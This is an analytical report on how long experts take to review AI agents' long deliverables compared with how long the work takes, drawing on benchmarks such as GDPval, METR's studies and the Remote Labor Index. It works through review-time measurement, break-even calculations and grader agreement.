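# How long experts take to review long AI agent work, compared with how long the work takes

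## What the review ratio is and how its two parts are measured

An AI agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a terminal, a browser or files. An episode is one complete attempt at a task. It produces a deliverable, such as a report, spreadsheet or code change, and a trajectory, the record of every step, tool call and output. Agents now attempt work that would take a professional hours or days, and someone usually has to judge the result before anyone can rely on it, pay for it or use it to score the agent.

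The review ratio is review time divided by task time. Review time is how long a qualified person spends judging one deliverable or trajectory, without repairing it. Task time is how long a qualified person would need to do the task unaided.

review ratio = review time ÷ task time

Suppose an analyst would need 7 hours to build a valuation model, and a colleague takes 1 hour to judge a model that an agent built. The review ratio is 1 ÷ 7, or about 14%. A ratio of 100% means that judging the work takes as long as doing it, and the ratio can exceed 100% if judging takes longer.

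### Why a person has to judge

Software can judge the work on some tasks. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a paper from the evaluation organisation METR, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) built their main measure of AI ability entirely from tasks that code can score. They acknowledge that solutions must therefore arrive in a format the code can check, which makes the tasks less open-ended and reduces the need for value judgments. A test can establish that a function returns the right number, but not that a legal memo gives advice a client should follow or that a code change suits its project. When the team tried agents on real issues from one of its own code repositories, it did not require the issues to have automatic checks. Maintainers, the people who look after the repository, graded each solution by hand, from 0 for a change that needed a fundamental rewrite to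 1 for a change they could merge as is.

A halfway arrangement uses a rubric, a list of specific criteria that a grader scores separately. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 480 tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law. Experts wrote about four true-or-false criteria per task, and a language model applied them, agreeing with expert labels on 98.5% of 747 checks. Experts no longer had to make each judgment, but they still had to write the criteria and label the sample used to test the model. The criteria also cover only what a task needs to count as complete.

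*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) makes the same point with a formal model, in which *E* is the effort a task takes. For routine work whose output can't be checked automatically, such as a standard report, the remaining human effort is *c<sub>v</sub>E*, where *c<sub>v</sub>* is the effort of verifying as a fraction of the task's effort. For novel work, the human must also specify what is wanted, and the effort rises to (*ν* + *c<sub>v</sub>*)*E*, where *ν* is the novel share. The coefficient *c<sub>v</sub>* is close to a review ratio, but the model treats it as a constant, and only measurement can show whether real review times grow in proportion to task times.

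### What review time leaves out

Review time ends when the reviewer reaches a verdict. Fix time, the time a person needs to bring the deliverable to an acceptable state, is a separate quantity, but the two are hard to separate in practice because reviewers tend to correct small errors as they read. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), an independent researcher's essay on measuring the time AI saves, splits assisted work into minutes spent specifying the task, waiting for the draft, checking it and repairing it. Even if the draft needs no repair, the speedup cannot exceed *H* ÷ (*P* + *L* + *V*), where *H* is the number of minutes the task takes unaided and *P*, *L* and *V* are the minutes spent specifying, waiting and checking. In the valuation example, the one-hour review would limit the speedup to sevenfold even if the agent needed no instructions, worked instantly and made no mistakes.

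Waiting time causes more confusion, mostly in software, where companies log every proposed change. Meta (2022) tracked both "Time In Review", the hours a code change spends waiting for a reviewer to act, and "Eyeball Time", the time reviewers spend looking at it. Only Eyeball Time resembles review time as defined here. Meta watched it because a fall would suggest that reviewers had begun approving changes without reading them. In early 2021 the median Time In Review was a few hours, and the slowest quarter of changes took as long as a day. Meta published no corresponding figures for Eyeball Time.

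Later studies of code review also mostly report elapsed time. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) found a 35% lower median "diff review wall time" for changes that went through an automated review system. This measure includes both the time a change waits for review and the time it is under review, so the drop may come entirely from shorter queues. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at one company, measures "review lead" from the first human review until the change merges or closes. This includes nights, weekends and any rework the author does in between. Elapsed time can also include a delay after a reviewer has accepted the change. According to *Mining Code Review Data to Understand Waiting Times Between Acceptance and Merging* (2022), cutting that delay could speed up reviews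 by 29–63% on the platform it examined.

Elapsed time is an upper limit on effort when a single reviewer does all the work inside the logged window. But a short elapsed time is poor evidence that review is quick, because a change can be merged with little or no review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that agent-written changes merge several times faster than human ones, but that 50.2% of them receive no review comments, compared with 37.9% of human changes. Some of the changes approved without comment may have been read carefully, but others were probably not read at all.

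The review ratio leaves out the agent's running time. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) found that agents took 88.3% less time than human workers on tasks that both completed successfully. At that rate, an agent would finish the 7-hour valuation model in about 49 minutes. Dividing the 1-hour review by this running time would give 122%, while the review ratio, which divides it by the 7 hours of human work, is 14%. People also confuse running time with human working time when they interpret METR's "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts. METR explained in a January 2026 note that the hours in a time horizon are hours of human labour replaced, and that the AI is usually much faster.

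### Where review times come from

Researchers obtain review times in four main ways, and the differences matter because the resulting numbers look alike in print.

Software logs, which record when a reviewer opens an item and when they submit a verdict, are the closest thing to a measurement of review time. But a reviewer may leave the window open while away, or download a spreadsheet and work on it elsewhere, which the log may not record. Timed sessions can also include work other than review. *HANSEL* (2026), a study of an interface for checking web-browsing agents' answers, observed what participants did while being timed. One participant reproduced the agent's sorting and filtering steps one by one. In 23.8% of opening moves, participants went straight to an outside browser and redid the task without using the agent's answer, so part of the recorded review time was spent doing the task.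 The study analyzed completion times only for the 88 trials in which the participant submitted a correct answer. This is sensible for comparing interfaces, but it excludes reviewers who reached a wrong verdict, whether quickly or slowly.

It is easier to have reviewers report afterwards how long the job took, but people round, forget interruptions, and can be wrong in a consistent direction. Lijo points to a METR trial in which software developers misjudged how much AI had sped them up by about 40 percentage points. They were judging a speedup rather than the length of one review, but their error gives little reason to trust remembered review times to the nearest five minutes.

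The organisers of a study choose a time limit in advance, but it is easy to mistake for a measured review time because papers report it in minutes. Reviewers may finish far sooner, and the limit caps review time only if the organisers enforce it. *Remote Labor Index* (2025), a benchmark of freelance projects, reports that most evaluations finished before the time limit and a few exceeded it. A tight limit can also cut reviews short, so that the recorded time is low because reviewers rushed their verdicts.

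If a study reports only the total review time, dividing it by the number of items gives an average. For example, a team that spends 100 hours grading 200 deliverables averages 30 minutes each. The true review time is shorter if the 100 hours include training sessions and disputes over the grading scale. If three people graded every deliverable, each spent an average of 10 minutes on it, and the 30 minutes are person-minutes, the combined time of all its reviewers. The ratio can use either figure, depending on whether it is meant to measure the total time behind a three-person verdict or the time one person spends reading. The average also doesn't show how much review time varies between items, and a few very hard ones may account for most of the hours.

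### Where task times come from

Task times have the same range of origins. The best kind comes from a record of a person doing the whole job. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) uses such records for 220 tasks from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of professional work. Each record covers setting up the task, reading the sources, doing the work and checking it. A second set of records covers experts who used AI, including the time they spent waiting for its output. These do not count as task time because the experts had help.

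Measured task times depend on which attempts are counted and how they are averaged. For most of their tasks, Kwa and colleagues used the geometric mean of the successful human attempts. They discarded the failures because people gave up for reasons unrelated to the task, but the method biases task times downward, especially for long tasks, where often fewer than half the attempts succeeded. Bonuses for finishing faster than other participants also bias the times downward. METR estimates that using arithmetic means would raise the times by about 25%, which would lower a review ratio of 14% to 11%. Some task times were not measured. Kwa and colleagues assigned 8 hours to one group of machine-learning research tasks because that was the time limit, and they relied on researchers' estimates for 21 others. METR acknowledges in a note that most of the longer tasks have no measured human time.

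Expert estimates of task time can be too high. In APEX-Agents, the experts who tagged each task also estimated how long a professional would need for it, and the average over all 480 tasks was 1.82 hours. Vidgen and colleagues then had other experts, who had neither written nor reviewed the tasks in question, complete 96 of them from scratch. Those 96 took 1.37 hours on average, against an estimate of 1.70 hours for the same tasks, so the estimate was too high by 0.33 hours, or about 24% of the measured time. The paper instead reports an overestimate of "0.45 hours or 33%", apparently from subtracting the measured 1.37 hours from the 1.82-hour estimate for the whole benchmark. Overestimating task time makes the review ratio too low. For example, a 20-minute review of an average task in that sample would take 20% of the estimated time but 24% of the measured time.

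Experts sometimes underestimate how long a task takes. Kwa and colleagues found that annotators guessed too low for hired programmers on the easiest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of issues from open-source software projects. The annotators had assumed an engineer with a few hours' familiarity with the code, but the hired programmers had none.

That gap in familiarity can cause far more error than any other source. In their trial on internal issues, Kwa and colleagues recorded how long the maintainers took and also asked outside contractors to fix the same issues. Times for both groups exist for only four issues.

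| Issue | Maintainer (minutes) | Contractor (minutes) | Contractor ÷ maintainer | Score of contractor's solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 81 | 16.2 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 20 | 113 | 5.7 | 0.25 |
| 9-2 (contractor did a slight variant) | 5 | 69 | 13.8 | 1.0 |
| 11 | 5 | 93 | 18.6 | 0.75 |

The paper summarises the gap as 5 to 18 times. The contractors were skilled professionals, but they did not know the codebase or some of its tools. The direction of the effect is hard to doubt, but four issues are too few to establish its size, and on issue 8 the contractor spent 113 minutes and still submitted a change that needed corrections before merging.

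Review time also depends on who does the reviewing, though less than work time depends on who does the work. Contractors took 8 minutes on average to score one attempt at these issues and maintainers took 3.5, and the maintainers agreed with one another far more closely than the contractors did. A 3.5-minute review is 70% of the 5 minutes a maintainer spent on issue 1, but 4% of the 81 minutes a contractor spent. These percentages only illustrate how much the ratio depends on who does the work, because 3.5 minutes is an average over all the issues and the easy ones were quicker to score. The right denominator is the time taken by whoever would do the work if the agent did not. For a team deciding whether to hand small repairs to an agent, that person is the maintainer, so the higher ratio is the relevant one.

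### Averaging over many tasks

A study of many tasks can average the tasks' individual ratios or divide average review time by average work time, and the two results can differ. Suppose a short task takes 1 hour of work and 30 minutes of review, a ratio of 50%, and a long one takes 10 hours of work and 1 hour of review, a ratio of 10%. The average of the ratios is 30%, while the ratio of the averages is 0.75 hours of review over 5.5 hours of work, or about 14%. Lijo, discussing the same problem for time saved, shows that a ratio of averages weights each task's ratio by the task's length, so the long task here counts ten times as much as the short one. The two methods also give different results for METR's four issues, where contractors took about 10 times as long as maintainers in total, but about 14 times as long when the ratios for each issue are averaged.

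The ratio of averages is useful for budgeting reviewers' hours across a whole batch of work, while the average of ratios estimates what to expect from the next task drawn at random. Published figures usually allow only the ratio of averages, because papers tend to give one mean review time and one mean task time, and an average of ratios requires both times for every task. The ratio of averages is reliable only when the two means cover the same tasks, and the 33% in APEX-Agents does not seem to meet that condition.

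## Professional deliverables in GDPval

GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, reports how long experts take on average to do a set of tasks and to review agents' attempts at them. Patwardhan and colleagues chose 44 mainly digital occupations with high total wages, including lawyers, nurses, industrial engineers and concierges, from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. OpenAI published 220 of these, five per occupation, and hired experts to grade agents' attempts at them.

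Each task consists of a request, often some reference files, and a finished deliverable by a human expert. In one, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to turn instructions and screenshots into a formatted PDF that explains how to handle reservations for members' accommodation. The outputs are typically Microsoft Office files, according to Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us*, though some tasks call for video, audio or engineering designs.

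OpenAI's graders used pairwise comparison. A grader from the relevant occupation read the request and the reference files, ranked two or more unlabelled deliverables for the same task and wrote a justification. Each model attempted each task three times and three graders judged each attempt, so each model had nine comparisons per task. Although the deliverables were unlabelled, Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have recognised some models, since OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

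### The two averages

On average, a GDPval task takes an expert 404 minutes to do and 109 minutes to review, a review ratio of 27%.

The 404 minutes come from experts' reports, not timed work. The expert who wrote each task reported how long it takes in practice, and several reviewers from the same occupation checked the figure and corrected errors. The 109 minutes come from software that monitored the graders, and the average includes only each grader's first comparison on a given task.

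Patwardhan and colleagues also convert both times into money, using the median US hourly wage for each occupation. The work costs $361 per task and the review $86, or 24% as much. If both conversions use the same wages for the same tasks, the fact that this ratio is lower than the ratio in time is a hint that review takes a smaller share of task time in better-paid occupations. The paper gives review time only as a single average, although it breaks down win rates by sector, occupation, file type and task length.

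### How firm the 27% is

A GDPval grader read at least two deliverables, whereas someone who hands a task to an agent usually reads one. If the request and files take *F* minutes to read and each deliverable takes *D* minutes, comparing two deliverables takes *F* + 2*D* = 109 minutes and reviewing one takes *F* + *D*. A single review could therefore take as little as 54.5 minutes, if graders spent all their time on the deliverables, or close to 109, if they spent nearly all of it on the request and files. That would be between 13% and 27% of the time the work took, and it could be less if graders often ranked more than two deliverables at once. But one of the deliverables was a human expert's solution, and a reviewer without one to compare against might need longer.

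Counting only a grader's first review of each task also raises the average. Graders who return to a task to judge another deliverable already know the request and the files, and Patwardhan and colleagues expect them to review faster. Elsewhere they say a comparison takes "over an hour" on average, which may include repeat reviews. One hour would be 15% of 404 minutes. The first-review average is a better estimate for someone judging a single piece of work, but it would overstate the hours needed to grade a whole benchmark.

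The 404-minute average task time comes from experts who built the tasks from their own work, while the 109-minute average review time comes from graders who had not seen the tasks before. GDPval's requests contain much more context than a typical code issue, so this gap in familiarity is probably smaller than the one between METR's contractors and maintainers. Still, graders might have needed more than 404 minutes to do the tasks themselves, and a manager who already knows the job might review the work in less than 109.

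Pay could have lengthened or shortened review time. Graders earned at least $40 an hour, which gave them no reason to hurry, but OpenAI sometimes offered bonuses for grading faster, subject to quality checks. Its staff also monitored how long graders took.

The task time is less certain than the review time. A separate table of task characteristics gives a mean of 9.49 hours (569 minutes) for the same 220 tasks, which would lower the ratio to 19%. The paper does not explain the difference, but the dollar values suggest that the two means come from different sets of estimates. The average task is worth $398 in the table and $361 in the speed analysis, a difference of only $37 for 2.8 more hours of work. That is about $14 an hour, less than the pay in most of these occupations.

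The self-reported times may also be too high. If GDPval's writers overestimated by about 24%, as the experts behind APEX-Agents did, the true task time would be about 326 minutes and the ratio would be 33%.

| Review time | Task time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 109 minutes, logged on first looks | 404 minutes, self-reported and checked | 27% |
| 109 minutes, logged on first looks | 569 minutes, from the table of task characteristics | 19% |
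| 109 minutes, logged on first looks | 326 minutes, if writers overestimated as in APEX-Agents | 33% |
| Over 60 minutes, reported average per comparison | 404 minutes, self-reported and checked | Over 15% |
| 54.5 minutes, the lowest estimate for reading one deliverable of two | 404 minutes, self-reported and checked | 13% |

Dividing the shortest review time in the table by the longest task time gives about 10%. The range of 10% to 33% is wide, but even at 10%, reviewing an eight-hour day's work takes about 50 minutes.

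These are ratios of averages, and they may be a poor guide to any one task because GDPval's tasks vary so much in length. According to the table of task characteristics, the median task takes 5 hours, a quarter take less than 2.4 hours, and the longest takes 100. A 109-minute review would take 76% as long as a 2.4-hour task, but only about 2% as long as a 100-hour one. Short tasks are presumably quicker to review than average, but working out the typical ratio would require a review time for each task.

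### When reviewing saves time

Patwardhan and colleagues use the two averages to estimate whether delegating to an agent is worthwhile. In their simplest workflow, an expert asks the agent for one deliverable, reviews it, and does the whole task by hand if the deliverable is not good enough:

expected time = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*

Here *M* is the agent's running time, *R* is review time and *H* is task time. The win rate, *w*, is the share of the agent's deliverables that graders rated better than the human expert's, with ties counted as failures.

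Delegating saves time if the expected time is less than *H*. Subtracting *H* from both sides and rearranging gives the break-even win rate:

*w* > (*M* + *R*) ÷ *H*

The expert spends 109 minutes reviewing each deliverable, but avoids the 404 minutes of work only when the deliverable is good enough. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per task, so to break even, (4.5 + 109) ÷ 404, or 28%, of its deliverables must be good enough. This is the review ratio plus about one percentage point for running time.

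The formula can be checked against the four OpenAI models in the 2025 analysis. The running times below are derived from the paper's comparison of agent and human speed, and the expected times from the formula.

| Model (2025 analysis) | Win rate | Running time (minutes) | Expected time (minutes) | Speedup over 404 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 1.2 | 464 | 0.87x |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 2.2 | 398 | 1.02x |
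| o3 | 35.2% | 2.5 | 373 | 1.08x |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 4.5 | 360 | 1.12x |

The speedups match the published ones. GPT-4o's win rate was far below the break-even rate, and using it would have added an hour to the expert's time per task. o4-mini's win rate was just above break-even, and it saved about 6 minutes. GPT-5 saved 44 minutes, or 11% of the task time, which is the difference between its 39% win rate and the 28% break-even rate. Without any review or rework, GPT-5 was 90 times faster than the expert.

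The same calculation in money gives a break-even win rate of 24%, because review costs 24% as much as the work and GPT-5's fee was under a dollar per task. GPT-5's cost advantage was 1.18x.

An expert could also keep asking for new deliverables until one is good enough. With unlimited attempts, the expected time is (*M* + *R*) ÷ *w*, which is less than *H* under the same condition as before. Retrying therefore increases the time saved when the win rate is above break-even and the time lost when it is below. GPT-5's speedup rises to 1.39x, while GPT-4o's falls to 0.46x. Patwardhan and colleagues think this estimate understates the speedup, since an expert would improve the prompt after each failure and review faster each time. But the calculation also applies one average win rate to every task, and if an agent cannot do a particular task at all, the expert would review failed attempts forever.

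Using averages causes a similar problem even with a single attempt. Win rates in GDPval are highest on tasks under two hours and fall steadily as tasks get longer, so the agent's successes save less time than the formula implies. If an agent succeeds at a 2-hour task and fails at a 10-hour one, its win rate is 50%, but it has saved the expert only 2 of 12 hours, or 17%, before subtracting review time.

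The calculation also leaves out the time spent writing the request. GDPval supplies detailed prompts, and graders judged 89% of them well specified. If an expert needed 30 minutes to write such a prompt, the break-even win rate would rise to 36% and GPT-5's speedup would fall to 1.04x. When Patwardhan and colleagues tested GPT-5 on prompts cut to 42% of their original length on average, its results got worse because it struggled to work out the missing context.

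The comparison is unfair to agents in at least one respect, because it counts the time spent reviewing the agent's work but not the human's. In many offices a supervisor would check both. If checking a human's deliverable also took 109 minutes, the unaided workflow would take 513 minutes, the break-even rate would fall to 22%, and GPT-5's speedup would rise to 1.20x.

The assumption that matters most is that every failed deliverable requires a complete redo. Lijo replaces it with a range. At one extreme a failed deliverable takes a full 404 minutes to put right, which gives the paper's 1.12x. At the other it takes no time to fix, and only running time and review remain:

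404 ÷ (4.5 + 109) = 3.56

Review therefore limits the speedup to about 3.6x in any workflow where an expert reviews every deliverable, however good the agent is. If the agent worked instantly, the limit would be 3.7x. The 3.6x limit depends on the same uncertain averages as the review ratio. An average task time of 569 minutes would raise it to 5.0x, and an average review time of 54.5 minutes would raise it to 6.8x.

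GPT-5's true speedup probably lies well inside Lijo's range, because many of its losing deliverables were usable. OpenAI asked other experts to rate the deliverables that had lost to the human expert's version. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and in another 23% the rater preferred GPT-5's version after all. The remaining ratings, roughly half, were acceptable but weaker than the human's work. If only the bad and catastrophic deliverables needed redoing, they would make up at most 18% of the total, and the speedup would be about 2.2x. This assumes that the reviewer can identify them and that they are spread evenly across short and long tasks.

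Records of people working with AI on the same 220 tasks give a lower figure. In *Joules-to-GDP*, experts who used AI spent about 23% less time, including review and correction, than experts who worked alone, a speedup of 1.30x. The average weights some occupations more heavily than others, and these experts could work alongside the AI instead of choosing between accepting its work and starting again. Their deliverables also seem to have been better than those of unaided experts. The AI model GLM 5.2 matched or beat the AI-assisted work about half as often as the unaided work, although another AI model did most of that judging.

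### What 109 minutes of review buys

The formula treats the grader's verdict as correct, but two GDPval graders often disagree. Patwardhan and colleagues score a verdict as 1 if the grader prefers the agent's deliverable, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the grader prefers the human's. Agreement between two graders is 1 minus the difference between their scores, so it is 0 if they prefer opposite deliverables and 0.5 if only one of them calls a tie. Average agreement is 70.8%, compared with the 50% expected if both graders picked a winner by tossing a coin.

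A simple model gives a rough estimate of one grader's accuracy. Suppose that one deliverable really is better, that there are no ties, and that each grader independently picks the better one with probability *p*. Two graders then agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². An agreement rate of 70.8% implies a *p* of about 82%, so a grader who has spent 109 minutes on a comparison would still choose the wrong deliverable about 18% of the time.

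If graders are right 82% of the time, GPT-5's measured win rate of 39% corresponds to a true rate of about 33%, and roughly three in ten of the deliverables they preferred to the human's would be worse. Their judgments are still usable, but a single reading offers little protection against choosing the worse version when the two are close in quality.

Under the same assumptions, a majority vote of three graders would be right more often, about 92% of the time. But their first reviews would take 327 person-minutes in total, or 81% of the time needed to do the task. An expert who insisted on a three-person verdict would therefore save time only if the agent succeeded on more than 82% of tasks.

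Some of the disagreement is probably a matter of taste. GDPval's experts also considered structure, style and appearance, and two competent lawyers can prefer different memos even if neither missed an error and both think either memo is fit to send. Agreement on which deliverable is better is therefore weak evidence of how often reviewers would agree that one is acceptable, which is what an employer usually needs to know. It is even weaker evidence of how often they catch a serious mistake. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing deliverables as catastrophic, and the paper's savings estimates leave out the cost of such mistakes.

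Agreement is higher for weaker models, whose work is easier to tell apart from a human's. If that pattern holds, comparisons will become less reliable as agents improve, unless graders spend longer on each one.

OpenAI also built an automated grader that reads the request, the files, two deliverables and a rubric. It agreed with human graders 65.7% of the time, about 5 percentage points less often than they agreed with one another. The human graders' 109 minutes thus produced only a little more agreement than a much cheaper automated check. But OpenAI still recommends human experts, the automated grader did worse on the output of OpenAI's more capable models, and OpenAI excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader could not grade them reliably. The AI judge in *Joules-to-GDP* matched human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons, or 72%, but this study counted a tie as a win. With so few comparisons,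 the true rate could plausibly be between 55% and 84%.

### Newer results

Agents have improved considerably since the 2025 analysis, in which the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with human experts. By the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, the best model won or tied roughly 74%, according to OpenAI's GDPval poster there by Patwardhan and colleagues.

If wins and ties both count as acceptable, the agent runs for 4.5 minutes and review still takes 109 minutes, the speedup would be 1.24x at a success rate of 47.6% and 1.85x at 74%. At 74%, review would take up half of the expected time, compared with 30% for GPT-5 in the original calculation. As the success rate rises, the expert spends less time redoing failed work, and the speedup approaches the maximum that review time allows.

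Running time could matter more for recent agents. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, counted 24 turns per GDPval task for GPT-6 Astra at its maximum effort setting, 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60 for both Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. An hour of running time would reduce the 1.85x speedup to 1.47x if the expert waited for the agent to finish, but an expert who did other work in the meantime would lose almost no time.

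The 109-minute average may no longer be right. It comes from graders judging the work of 2025 models, and cleaner deliverables might be quicker to read, or might contain errors that take longer to find. Later work on these tasks has moved towards other kinds of scoring. *Joules-to-GDP* used an AI judge for its main results, and its records of experts working with AI do not separate review from prompting and correction. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* (2026) scored 201 of the tasks with GDPval's official rubrics instead of the rate of wins and ties. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for its September 2026 model, does not include GDPval in its table of professional benchmarks.

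## Freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index covers much longer work than GDPval, but its reviews are far shorter. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies AI training data and evaluations, released this benchmark of 240 freelance projects in October 2025. Professionals reported spending an average of 28.9 hours on each project, and evaluators took an average of 11.4 minutes to judge an agent's attempt. Review therefore took about 0.7% as long as the professionals' work, compared with 27% in GDPval.

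Most of the projects come from Upwork, an online marketplace for freelance work. The team recruited 358 freelancers, collected 550 samples of past work and kept those that an agent could attempt without further information from the client. The projects span 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, including animation, 3D modelling, architecture, graphic design and audio production. One project is to produce bathroom designs, furniture layouts and a clean floor plan from a scanned plan and photographs of the site. Another is to build a web game in which players merge falling objects.

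### How evaluators reach a verdict

An evaluator first reads the brief and looks through the input files and the reference deliverable, which is the professional's own finished work. They then open the agent's files in a web-based viewer that displays dozens of formats, from spreadsheets to 3D models, and compare them with the brief and the reference. Finally they choose one of three ratings and write a justification:

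1. The agent's work does not satisfy the brief as well as the reference does, or is of much lower quality, and a reasonable client would reject it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well as the reference does, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It is acceptable and better overall than the reference.

The "automation rate" is the share of projects rated 2 or 3. If the professional's version has a minor flaw or lacks something inessential, evaluators must excuse the same fault in the agent's version.

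The team tried rubrics in preliminary tests but dropped them. A deliverable could meet every criterion and still fall below professional standards, especially in design, where much of what a client wants is hard to write down. A holistic verdict is also quicker, because the evaluator can go straight to the worst problem instead of working through a list. The team instructed evaluators to stop and fail the project as soon as they found a flaw that made the deliverable unusable.

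Three evaluators judge each project independently and the majority decides. *Remote Labor Index* also mentions two or three evaluations per project, presumably because two matching verdicts settle the vote. The evaluators were a mix of trained workers and subject experts, in proportions the paper does not give. All had to study videos and documents about the procedure and common AI failures. The team audited their work and revised the instructions until the evaluators agreed on at least 85% of a random subset of projects. The paper says that judging the deliverables often requires "on-the-job learning", so some evaluators were probably working outside their own trade.

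### Time limits and average times

The team asked evaluators to spend no more than 20 minutes judging an agent's work against the human work, and no more than 30 minutes comparing two agents' deliverables to rank the agents. The team set these soft limits after preliminary tests, so the ratios based on them are not measurements. The team also gives average times but doesn't explain whether the viewer logged them or the evaluators reported them.

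| Review | Minutes | Share of mean task time (28.9 hours) | Share of median task time (11.5 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict, reported average | 11.4 | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| One verdict, soft limit | 20 | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| Comparison of two agents, reported average | 17.4 | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| Comparison of two agents, soft limit | 30 | 1.7% | 4.3% |
| Three verdicts, from the reported average | 34.2 person-minutes | 2.0% | 5.0% |

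The last column gives a better idea of a typical project, because a few very long projects, of up to 450 hours, raise the mean task time. But it divides an average review time by a median task time, so it is not the median of the individual projects' ratios.

Comparing two agents took 6 minutes longer than judging one, which suggests that evaluators spent about 6 minutes on each agent's deliverable and 5.4 minutes on the brief, input files and reference. Evaluators judging one agent may have spent even less time on its work, since they could reject it after finding one fatal flaw, but had to look further to decide which of two failures was closer to success.

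The task times are less certain than the review times. The professionals reported them from memory or their own records and often rounded them, and the team used the midpoint when someone gave a range. Task times exist for only 84% of the projects, so the review times and task times do not cover exactly the same work. The reported prices are some evidence that the hours are not inflated, because inflated hours would make the projects look badly paid. The average price of $633 for 28.9 hours is about $22 an hour, whereas the freelancers the team recruited had earned an average of $23,364 for 2,341 hours on Upwork, or about $10 an hour. Even if the true task times were half as long, the average review would take 1.3% of the mean task time and 3.3% of the median.

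### Why a few minutes were enough

The best agent in the 2025 tests, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects, and most of the failures were easy to see. Across roughly 400 evaluations, 17.6% of deliverables had corrupt or empty files or similar technical faults, 35.7% were incomplete and 45.6% were of poor quality, with some having more than one of these problems. One agent delivered an 8-second video when the client wanted 8 minutes. An evaluator can reject a video like that quickly, no matter how many hours the professional's version took.

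The 11.4-minute average is therefore mostly the time needed to reject bad work. If an acceptable deliverable took an hour to review, those reviews would add only 1.5 minutes to the average at a pass rate of 2.5%, and rejections would still average about 10 minutes. Good work could thus take much longer to review than the average suggests. The team expects evaluations to take longer as agents come closer to completing the projects.

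Evaluators also had a finished professional version on the screen, which a client who hands a project to an agent would not have. At a review ratio of 0.7%, even the 2025 version of Manus would have been worth using by the break-even calculation used for GDPval, ignoring running time. A 2.5% chance of avoiding 28.9 hours of work saves 43 minutes on average, while reaching a verdict takes 11.4 minutes. But the saving disappears if a client without a professional version for comparison needs 43 minutes to decide, which seems quite likely for a set of architectural plans or a working game.

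The choice of projects probably lowered the ratio too. The team left out work that evaluators could not easily judge in a web-based viewer, such as back-end development (the server software behind a website) and desktop applications. Someone has to install and test such software before accepting it. The team also excluded work whose results take time to appear, such as search-engine optimisation, but did not exclude projects merely because they took a long time to inspect. It left out most categories of writing as well, partly because agents could already do much of that work. Reading a long report takes more time than noticing that a drawing looks childlike.

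### What 94% agreement means

*Remote Labor Index* reports that evaluators agreed on 94.4% of verdicts. That sounds like strong evidence that 11.4 minutes is enough, but evaluators who fail nearly everything will agree most of the time whatever they look at. Suppose two evaluators each pass 2.5% of deliverables at random, without opening a file. The probability that they agree is

0.975² + 0.025² = 0.951

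or 95.1%, slightly more than the reported figure.

The real evaluators probably did better than this. The 2.5% is the best agent's rate after majority votes and audits, and individual evaluators must have passed more than that. If the 94.4% measures agreement on whether a deliverable passes, 5.6% of paired verdicts were split, and because each split includes one pass, evaluators passed at least 2.8% of deliverables on average. If both evaluators also passed another 2.5%, each would have passed 5.3%, chance agreement would be 90.0%, and the reported 94.4% would be 44% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Even then, a second evaluator would have passed only 47% of the deliverables that the first passed.

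The team re-examined every deliverable that evaluators had passed, which was practical because there were so few. The 11.4-minute average excludes this extra checking, so it understates how much review the deliverables counted as successes received. To check whether evaluators had rejected acceptable work, two of the paper's authors re-evaluated one attempt at each of 50 randomly chosen projects and found no such mistakes. From this sample, they could say with 95% confidence that such mistakes affected no more than 5.8% of cases. That limit is low, but it is more than twice the best agent's score, and the true automation rate could be as high as about 8%.

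Agreement on the comparisons between agents is more informative, because the answers were less lopsided. Evaluators could prefer either deliverable or call them equal. Two evaluators gave the same answer 56.9% of the time, against 33% if they had picked at random, and preferred opposite deliverables only 5.9% of the time. Evaluators could evidently see differences in quality within 17.4 minutes, although they often disagreed about whether a difference was large enough to matter.

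### Results in 2026

Scores have risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8% of projects, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1% for Fable 5. In November, *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) cited comparisons by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, that put its new Claude Fable 5.2 at 41.3%. The last column of the table applies the calculation above to each score.

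| Agent | Automation rate | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Manus (2025) | 2.5% | 95.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 88.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 84.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 73.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 67.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 66.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 51.5% |

The Remote Labor Index predicted that evaluators would agree less often as deliverables became more complex, and suggested using more experienced evaluators and longer reviews to compensate. Evaluators agreed 94% of the time in 2025, and it would be far more impressive if they still agreed that often about Fable 5.2's work.

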